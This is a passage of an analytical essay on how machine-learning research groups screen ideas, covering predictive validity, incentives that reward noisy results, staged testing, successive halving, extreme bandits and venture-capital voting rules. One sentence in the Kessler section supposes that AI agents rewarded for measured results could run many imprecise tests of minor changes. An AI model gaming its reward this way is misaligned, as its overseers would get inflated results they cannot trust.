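In Scannell and Bosley's model, every candidate has a score on a screen and a true outcome, which follow a joint normal distribution. They call the correlation between the two, ρ, the screen's predictive validity. The company keeps candidates whose score is above one threshold, and a candidate succeeds if its outcome is above another. A stricter score threshold requires more screening, because a company that keeps one candidate in 1,000 has to screen 1,000 for each one it keeps.

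Over much of the range studied, raising ρ by 0.1 increased the share of successes among the selected candidates more than screening ten times as many did. When ρ was very low, extra screening hardly helped. Several weak screens in a row didn't make up for the lack of a good one. When one candidate in ten was a success, a single screen with ρ = 0.9 required examining 14 candidates per success found, while three screens in a row, each with ρ = 0.6, required examining 70.

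These results count all successes equally, which may not suit machine learning. The table below applies the model with the best 1% of candidates counted as successes. The last column keeps the same rankings but gives the candidates values from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1.

| Screen | Share of selected candidates that succeed | Average value of a selected candidate |
|---|---|---|
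| ρ = 0.4, keeps the best 1 in 1,000 | 14% | about 26 |
| ρ = 0.5, keeps the best 1 in 1,000 | 23% | about 44 |
| ρ = 0.4, keeps the best 1 in 10,000 | 21% | about 47 |

When all successes count equally, a better screen works better than screening ten times as many candidates. When values are heavy-tailed, the two work about equally well, because a larger pool contains more ideas of extreme value. Scannell and Bosley's advice to improve the screen is still sound, but its advantage over testing more ideas is smaller.

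A single correlation can also hide the most important failures. Small models may rank most ideas correctly and misjudge only those whose gains appear at scale. The correlation would then be high even though the screen rejected the most valuable idea.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that good screens become redundant because researchers use them to find good treatments, then move on to diseases for which the available screens are worse. Something similar could happen in machine learning. If groups have already found most of the good ideas whose value small tests predict well, a larger share of the remaining good ideas will be ones whose value they predict poorly. A screen that worked well for ten years could then become less reliable even though nobody changed it.

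### The cost of adopting a dud

A dud that fails its full test wastes only the resources spent on that test. If the group adopts a dud, engineers also have to maintain its code, and everyone who adds a later change has to make that change work with it. Duds can also slow training. Twenty useless additions that each slow it by 1% increase the compute a recipe needs by 22%, which cancels a 1.2× gain from another idea.

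Adopted duds also distort later comparisons against the baseline. An idea that only undoes a slightly harmful change will look like a winner, and a good idea that conflicts with a useless change may look like a dud.

The largest known example of adopting a flawed idea may be Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data, since replacing it brought an estimated 3.7× gain by 2023. A group that weighs only the risk of missing a valuable idea against the risk of wasting a test ignores the harm from adopting a flawed one.

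These drawbacks justify a strict standard for adoption, but not necessarily a strict first screen, because a change that fails its first test is never added to the recipe. But a lenient first screen leaves later tests with more useless changes to filter out. If 1,000 useless changes reach a test with a significance level of 0.01, about ten will pass by chance.

### Rewards for lucky results

More weak ideas will reach the test if people earn credit for passing it. Kessler (2026), in *Rewarding Noise*, studied this incentive at companies where one team owns a product and other teams propose changes to it. The proposing teams choose how many tests to run and how ambitious to make their ideas, within a limited budget. More tests leave fewer users for each, so the results are noisier. Each launched feature also burdens the product's owner by making the product more complex.

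If a team gets credit for the measured effect of each launch, it gains from noise. Suppose true effects average zero with a standard deviation of σ, and measurement error has a standard deviation of τ. Kessler's equations then imply that the credit exceeds the true improvement by a factor of

1 + τ²/σ².

If the noise is twice as large as the spread of true effects, teams get credit for five times what they achieved. They gain by running a larger number of imprecise tests of minor changes than the owner would like. Kessler also shows that, under some further assumptions, a team whose tests take almost no resources will run as many as it can and put almost no effort into ambitious ideas. The same could happen in groups that use AI agents to propose and test changes and reward the agents for the measured result.

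Kessler's remedy is to multiply each measured effect by σ²/(σ² + τ²), so that noisy results earn less credit. One part of Amazon began using scores of this kind in 2024. Over the following year, the number of tests fell by about 15% and the typical standard error by more than 30%. The estimated spread of true effects also grew. He estimates that testing became about 60% more valuable, although the company launched fewer than half as many features. Amazon changed its launch criteria at the same time, so he can't isolate the effect of the new scores. Another part of Amazon, which kept the old scores, ran more tests than before, with little change in their precision.

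Bing's advice to run many small tests rests on calculations that assume whoever chooses the tests cares about true value. Kessler's teams care about credit, so Amazon's experience does not necessarily contradict that advice. Kessler's formula also assumes normally distributed effects and reduces every result by the same proportion at a given noise level. If value has a heavy tail, the formula discounts the largest results too much, which would give teams less reason to look for them.

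*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how to pay an engineer who knows more than the company about an idea's quality. A bonus for each launch can encourage worthless tests. If a useless feature has a 2.5% chance of passing, the engineer can expect to profit from testing it whenever the bonus is more than 40 times the engineer's own cost.

Giving engineers a share of a feature's long-run value is less safe than it looks, because companies usually can't make them pay for the full harm of a bad launch. The engineers then gain from lucky successes and lose little from failures. Liu and colleagues found that the best contract sometimes combines a bonus for successful tests with a share of the value, and sometimes uses only the bonus. Paying for successful tests therefore isn't always a mistake, but the bonus has to be small enough that weak ideas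 aren't worth submitting.

### Missed ideas that return

Rejecting a valuable idea does less harm if someone later rediscovers it. Forethought argues that growing compute makes scale-dependent ideas hard to overlook, even when they are badly implemented. If so, these ideas are likely to be rediscovered, and wrongly rejecting one would usually delay its benefits rather than lose them entirely.

Suppose a group tests ideas with 1% of the compute of its largest run. We can estimate the delay for an idea that matches the baseline at 10^19 operations and whose gain grows 1.9-fold with each tenfold increase in compute.

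| Compute of the largest run (operations) | Gain in the small test | Gain in the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1× | 3.6× |
| 10^22 | 1.9× | 6.9× |
| 10^23 | 3.6× | 13× |

The group drops the idea at first, but would probably notice it once its budget had grown tenfold. If budgets quadruple every year, that growth takes about 20 months. Until then, the group's largest runs need 3.6 to 6.9 times as much compute as they would with the idea.

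Forethought also points out that an idea worth 3× today might be worth 100× if researchers discover it later and use it with more compute. The later discovery would be more dramatic, but the delay wouldn't be beneficial, because a group that had found the idea early would get the same 100× later, along with the smaller gains in between.

Some delays do much more harm than others. A developer about to begin its largest run can't add a new architecture halfway through, so finding an idea a month late can mean losing the whole gain for that run. A company may also lose customers to a rival that finds the idea first, and any ideas that build on the missed one are delayed too. Strict pruning is more reasonable for a small group that can copy winners from other people's publications than for a leading company whose rivals keep their best methods secret, because the small group loses less when it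 misses an idea.

Rediscovery isn't certain either. If an idea's gain is the same at every scale, extra compute doesn't make it easier to notice. If compute stops growing, ideas that need more of it stay hidden. Somebody also has to test the idea again. Mixtures of experts took 26 years to go from the original proposal to a sparse version in a large language model.

### Ideas that are expensive to assess

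Reinhardt (2022), in the blog essay *Efficiency, Fat Ideas, and False Negatives*, calls an idea lean if a group can learn what it is worth in an afternoon, and fat if it needs months of work before anyone can judge it.

An idea can be lean because experiments are cheap, as they often are in software, or because a calculation already strongly supports it. Reinhardt's example of the second is SpaceX's reusable rocket, which was very hard to build but would clearly make launches much cheaper if it worked. Fat ideas include much of basic science. He notes that curiosity about the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard, eventually led to GLP-1 drugs, and research on yogurt cultures led to CRISPR gene editing.

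Reinhardt argues that anyone who wants the highest return per dollar should kill ideas quickly and prefer a thousand false negatives to one expensive false positive. This rule favours lean ideas, and he thinks it distorts which ideas people start, support or abandon early.

Suppose a lean idea takes 1 unit of work to assess and is worth 1,000 if it succeeds, while a fat one takes 100 units and is worth 50,000. Each has a 1% chance of success. A group has 2,000 units of work and 1,000 lean ideas.

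| | Lean ideas only | Lean ideas, then ten fat ones |
|---|---|---|
| Work used | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected value found | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Expected value per unit of work | 10 | 7.5 |
| Expected value minus work | 9,000 | 13,000 |

The group that stops after the lean ideas gets a higher return per unit but a lower total return. The other group will also usually look wasteful, because ten fat ideas have only about a 10% chance of producing any success.

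But if the group had 2,000 ideas of the same quality that each took few resources to test, it would be right to use all its resources on them and drop the more demanding ideas untested. Strict pruning of demanding ideas is therefore right while good, less demanding ones remain. It becomes a mistake when the less demanding ideas are no longer as promising and the group still rejects anything that takes more resources to assess.

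Reinhardt's examples are all fat ideas that succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how many others took years of work and produced nothing. In machine learning, ideas whose gains appear only at scale are fat almost by definition, because small tests can't show whether they work. If a group compares such an idea with a lean one, such as an optimizer it can test overnight, and ranks them by results per unit of compute, it will nearly always choose the optimizer. Whether that is a mistake depends on how good the group's remaining lean ideas are.

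## How can a research programme avoid losing rare large winners?

Most groups test ideas in stages, and which ideas they lose depends on how they divide compute between the stages. Suppose a group has 1,000 ideas and 4,000 units of compute. A small test uses 1 unit, a medium test 20 and a full test 500. The two designs below use the whole budget, and both promote the ideas with the best results at each stage.

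| | Wide design | Narrow design |
|---|---|---|
| Small tests | 1,000 (1,000 units) | 1,000 (1,000 units) |
| Medium tests | 100 (2,000 units) | 25 (500 units) |
| Full tests | 2 (1,000 units) | 5 (2,500 units) |
| **Chance of finding the large winner** | **50%** | **12.5%** |

The last row assumes that the ideas include one large winner, that it is equally likely to rank anywhere in the top 200 after the small tests, and that a medium test always identifies it. The wide design therefore finds the winner if it ranks in the top 100, and the narrow design only if it ranks in the top 25. A group that skipped the small tests, ran medium tests on 150 ideas chosen at random and kept two full tests would find the winner 15% of the time, which is still better than the narrow design.

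A less reliable medium test can reverse the result. Suppose the winner may rank anywhere in the top fifth of the ideas that get a medium test. In the wide design, the top fifth is 20 ideas, and the group can fully test only two of them, so its chance of finding the winner falls to 5%. In the narrow design, the top fifth is five ideas, and the group can fully test all of them, so its chance stays at 12.5%. The two designs do equally well if the winner may rank anywhere in the top 8%.

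The narrow design also finds more ordinary winners because it has three extra full tests. If half of the full tests on other ideas find an ordinary winner, and one in ten batches of 1,000 ideas contains a large winner, then a large winner must be worth more than about 40 ordinary ones for the wide design to be better on average. Neither design finds the large winner if the small test ranks it below the top 200.

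### Successive halving and late bloomers

Software that tunes hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which researchers choose before training) faces a similar problem. A popular solution, successive halving, trains every candidate for a short time, drops the worse half, doubles the budget for each remaining candidate, and repeats. Each round uses about the same compute, because half as many candidates get twice as much each. With 256 candidates, eight rounds leave one, and each of the last two gets 128 times the budget that each candidate had in the first round.

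According to *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), successive halving has outperformed more sophisticated methods that train every candidate in full, but it relies on candidates ranking similarly at different budgets. Late bloomers, which start slowly but eventually overtake the others, break this assumption. Repeated cuts make their loss more likely. If a late bloomer has a 30% chance of reaching the top half in each of the first three rounds, it has only a 2.7% chance of surviving all three.

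*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured how the error of many standard learning methods changes with the amount of training data, then ran successive halving on two groups of five methods. Successive halving almost always picked the best method or the runner-up when the methods' learning curves rarely crossed, but did so less often when the curves often crossed. The experiments used mostly older methods on tabular data, so they show how crossing curves cause errors but not how often the curves of new language-model ideas cross.

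In one study, keeping more finalists worked better, for the same compute, than predicting each candidate's final result from its early progress. Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025), in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, compared the two on neural networks that predict clicks on advertisements. They recorded 512 complete training runs for each of three network types, then simulated successive halving on random sets of 256. With 32 or more finalists, successive halving without prediction kept the best candidate in all 100 trials.

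Keeping 32 finalists out of 256 is practical when a full run takes little compute. A research group using the wide design can fully test only two ideas in 1,000, so it would have to keep the extra ideas at the medium stage.

*Hyperband* (2016) runs successive halving several times with different numbers of candidates, because the best pruning strictness isn't known in advance. When a full run takes 81 units and each cut keeps a third, it uses five settings. The strictest starts 81 candidates with one unit each, and the most lenient gives five candidates the full 81 units. The most lenient setting can't drop a candidate that improves late, but its five candidates will rarely include an idea that occurs once in 1,000. Hyperband therefore does more to protect a group from choosing the wrong pruning rule than to protect any particular rare winner.

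### Searching for the best single result

A group also has to decide where to look for ideas. The multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, models this kind of choice. Each arm gives random rewards from an unknown distribution, and the player sees only the reward from the arm they choose. In research, an arm could be a source of ideas, such as work on optimizers or on data, and a reward could be the gain from one idea. Standard bandit methods maximise total reward, so they look for the arm with the highest average.

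Extreme bandits, or max-k-armed bandits, count only the largest reward found. Carpentier and Valko (2026), in *Extreme bandits*, a paper that dates from 2014, studied arms with approximately Pareto tails. If P(reward above x) is close to C·x^(−α) for large x, the expected largest of n rewards is approximately

(C·n)^(1/α) · Γ(1 − 1/α),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The formula requires α above 1. For large n, the arm with the heaviest tail wins, even if its average is low. For example, suppose one source of ideas has α = 3 and a minimum value of 2, and another has α = 1.5 and a minimum of 0.2.

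| | Source with α = 3 | Source with α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 3 | 0.6 |
| Expected best of 10 ideas | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Expected best of 100 ideas | 12.6 | 11.6 |
| Expected best of 1,000 ideas | 27 | 54 |

A group that judged these sources by their averages would always choose the first. If it can use only the best idea it tests, that choice is right when it can test 100 ideas but wrong when it can test 1,000.

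Carpentier and Valko's algorithm, ExtremeHunter, first samples every arm several times to estimate its C and α. It then repeatedly chooses the arm whose expected largest reward could plausibly be the highest. They prove that its shortfall relative to a player who knows the best arm becomes negligible as n grows.

The proof is little help to a research group with a limited budget. It requires a minimum number of samples from each arm, and that minimum grows at least as fast as (ln n)^4. For n = 1,000, (ln n)^4 is already about 2,300, and the minimum also includes a constant that depends on the arms.

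The rewards may not be heavy-tailed either. Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025), in *Put CASH on Bandits*, examined the scores that different types of model reached during hyperparameter tuning. The scores had a maximum, most lay close to it, and the long tail consisted of poor results. Bandit methods designed for heavy tails do badly on such data. The team's own method, MaxUCB, instead chooses the arm with the highest value of

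best reward so far + (c·ln(t)/n)²,

where t is the total number of trials, n is the number of trials of that arm and c controls how much the method explores. It did better than earlier methods on four sets of benchmarks. But tuning known models isn't the same as inventing new ones. A group that doesn't know its tail could use a method that assumes no particular distribution, which *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (2021) recommends because searches of this kind can produce light or heavy tails.

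### Judging the trend across scales

A group can also measure how an idea's gain changes with compute, because an idea that loses small tests may lose by less as compute grows. In the earlier example of a missed idea that returns, the gain grows 1.9-fold with each tenfold increase in compute and reaches 1× at 10^19 operations. Tests at 10^17, 10^18 and 10^19 operations would show gains of 0.28×, 0.53× and 1×. A screen based only on the last result would drop the idea despite this upward trend.

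If each measured log gain has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimated slope has a standard error of 0.14. A group that keeps every idea with a slope above 0.3 would keep this idea 99% of the time. It would also keep about 17 of 990 duds whose true slope is zero. The two smaller tests add only 11% to the compute of the largest one.

The slope is a good reason to run a medium test but not to adopt the idea. Extrapolating the three results to 10^24 operations gives a predicted gain of 25×, with a 95% interval from about 5× to 130×. Even this interval assumes that the log gain follows a straight line, but the gain from switching to Chinchilla's rule shrank before it grew. Extrapolating its early trend would have wrongly predicted that the gain would keep shrinking.

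Studies of learning curves suggest similar caution. Yan and colleagues note that fitted curves often identify the best method no better than the latest measured results do. In their data, the typical squared error of a fitted curve was more than ten times larger when performance sometimes got worse with more data. In Lin and colleagues' study, the predictions did worse mainly because making them required data from complete training runs. A group that has kept records of past full-size runs already has some of this data.

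### Keeping rejected ideas for retesting

A research group can treat its rejections as provisional. *Towards Green Automated Machine Learning* (2021) describes Freeze-Thaw optimization, which pauses a training run that looks unpromising and resumes it if it becomes attractive again. A group can do the same with ideas if it keeps the code and records the scale and settings of each failed test and why it failed. It can then retest an idea when it has more compute, or when someone invents something the idea needed to work.

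Whether it is better to retest a failed idea or test a new one depends on how informative the first test was. In the earlier example of 1,000 ideas with ten winners, the strict screen passes 60% of winners and 5% of duds. An idea that fails has a 0.42% chance of being a winner, compared with 1% for a new idea. Retesting is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less than 42% of the resources needed to find, implement and test a new idea, which could be possible because the code already exists.

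Rejected ideas are worth more if the screen is biased against large winners. In the same example, suppose one winner is worth 100 and the other nine are worth 1 each. If the screen passes the large one only 20% of the time, an average rejected idea is worth 81% as much as an average new one. Retesting rejected ideas captures this extra value only if the second test removes the bias.

Apple breeders follow the opposite policy. In a comment on a blog post by benkuhn, gwern explains that they judge a new variety by a single bite and don't retest it if it fails, because a new seedling is very easy to produce and has a better chance than one that has already failed. The same reasoning applies to machine learning ideas when new ones are as easy to produce and the test is noisy but unbiased. It doesn't apply to an idea whose gain appears only at scale, because failing a small test is weak evidence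 against it.

### Letting one advocate carry an idea

People sometimes recognise an idea's potential before a test can measure it. Venture capital firms rely on this when they invest in new companies. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 large US firms and received 35 replies. For seed (earliest-stage) investments, 60% of these firms used a single-champion rule, which let one partner approve a deal whatever the others thought. Another 30% let one partner approve a deal unless someone vetoed it. For the next stage, the share using the single-champion rule fell to 20%.

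Returns are also more skewed at the seed stage. In data on 8,603 investment rounds, at least three quarters of seed rounds returned nothing, while a seed round at the 99th percentile returned 125 times the investment. At the latest stages, a round at the 99th percentile returned 20 times the investment.

Malenko and colleagues explain the voting rule with a model in which a project's value is the sum of several independent characteristics, and each partner can judge only one. If the characteristics have heavy tails, an exceptional project probably has one extraordinary strength and several ordinary features. For example, suppose two characteristics add to 8. If both follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, a split of 7 and 1 is about eight times as likely as 4 and 4. If both follow a standard normal distribution, 4 and 4 is about 8,000 times as likely as 7 and 1. A majority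 vote tends to reject a project with one great strength, because most partners see only its ordinary features.

In their numerical example, five partners judge projects with 20 characteristics and a tail index of 1.7, and the fund makes 25 investments.

| Votes needed | Chance that at least one investment returns ten times its cost or more |
|---|---|
| One of five | 55.7% |
| Three of five | 20.2% |
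| Five of five | 15% |

Malenko and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independent judgements exaggerates the difference. The single-champion rule is also worse at finding projects that are fairly good in many ways, and it fails if partners push projects for their own benefit. *Catching outliers*, a later version of the study, concludes that the rule is best only if the distribution of values has a heavy enough tail. The survey describes what successful firms do, so it can't show whether the rule made them successful.

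The model also explains why vetoes can be dangerous. In *Searching for outliers*, benkuhn (2022) argues that weaknesses are easier to see than strengths, so people who want rare successes should select for "maybe amazing" rather than "probably good." His example is the startup investor Y Combinator, whose partners thought Airbnb's idea was terrible but funded it because the founders impressed them. Airbnb was worth about $100 billion by late 2021. However, he chose this example with hindsight, and investors must also have backed many determined founders whose ideas turned out to be as bad as they seemed.

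A research group can limit the risk by giving each advocate a few medium tests instead of the power to adopt an idea. Suppose the wide design reserves 20 of its 100 medium tests for ideas that advocates choose from outside the top 80. The chance of finding the large winner by rank then falls from 50% to 40%. To make up for this, advocates must pick the winner at least one time in six when it ranks below the top 80. If they chose at random, they would pick it about one time in 46. But if the small test is biased and ranks the winner below the top 200, advocates are the group's only chance of finding it.

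### Auditing rejected ideas

A group could check its screen by giving a random sample of rejected ideas a larger test. This works well when mistakes are common. If 10% of the rejected ideas were winners, testing 50 of them would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one winner.

Audits are much worse at detecting rare winners. Suppose the group audits 50 rejected ideas and finds no winners. If 6% of rejected ideas were winners, this would happen about 5% of the time, since 0.94^50 is about 0.05. The group can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that winners make up less than about 6% of the rejected ideas. The wide design rejects 900 ideas after the small tests, so as many as 54 winners could remain among them.

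If only one of the 900 ideas is a large winner, the 50 audits have a 5.6% chance of including it. The group would have to audit 855 ideas to have a 95% chance. Even 50 audits at the medium scale use 1,000 units of compute, a quarter of the budget, which could have gone to ideas with better small-scale results.

Testing the screen on known winners takes fewer resources because the group doesn't have to search for them. The group can run 20 ideas that work in large models through the small test and count how many pass. If all 20 pass, the screen's sensitivity for ideas of this kind is at least 86% with 95% confidence. This estimate is probably too high for new ideas, because many known winners became known by passing small tests. It is most useful to include ideas that needed scale, such as mixture-of-experts models, and check whether the screen drops them.

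### What automated research selects for

AI agents can now carry out many of these tests, as in Prime Intellect's search and Karpathy's autoresearch. The simplest rule for such a system is to keep a change if it improves the score and undo it otherwise. This rule selects for changes that help immediately, on their own and at the scale of the test. If two changes each lower the score alone but raise it greatly together, the system will undo the first before it tries the second.

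The rule also favours lucky results. Suppose a system tries 100 useless changes and compares each result with the best score so far. The best score will rise to about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise above the true baseline. A real improvement of one standard deviation then has only about a 7% chance of beating it. The system can correct the inflated score by retesting the current best version with new random seeds.

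Evolutionary searches keep a population of programs and create new ones by changing or combining those with good scores. A program with a mediocre score can survive long enough for the search to find a change that works well with it, but its survival usually depends on its score in the small test. A program with a 90% chance of surviving each round has a 12% chance of lasting 20 rounds, and one with a 50% chance has about a one in a million chance. Keeping different kinds of program can improve these odds, but the search can't learn that an idea works at a larger scale without testing it there.

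The speedrun searches targeted a fixed, small model, so selecting for gains at that size was correct. Selecting this way becomes a problem when a developer uses the same kind of search to find ideas for a much larger model. The logs that automated systems keep of their failures can make later retests much easier, especially if they include the code. A developer could also change the score to reward ideas whose gains grow across several model sizes.

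Agents also make new ideas easier to produce. In *Superhuman science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022) studied a related change in fields such as drug discovery, where AI predicts which of many possible combinations are worth testing. In their model, better predictions can increase or decrease the demand for later tests, depending on the type of innovation. When those tests are expensive or ineffective, fewer ideas are worth starting and better predictions help less.

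Suppose agents in the wide design produce 10,000 ideas of the same quality as the original 1,000, and each small test uses a tenth as much of the budget. There are now ten large winners, but the group can still run only 100 medium tests and two full ones. If each winner is equally likely to rank anywhere in the top fifth after the small tests, its chance of getting a medium test falls from 50% to 5%. The group still finds 0.5 large winners on average.

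The extra ideas become useful if the small test improves too. If the test reliably ranked large winners in the top 2%, the group would find five of them on average at the medium stage, which is more than it has full tests to confirm.
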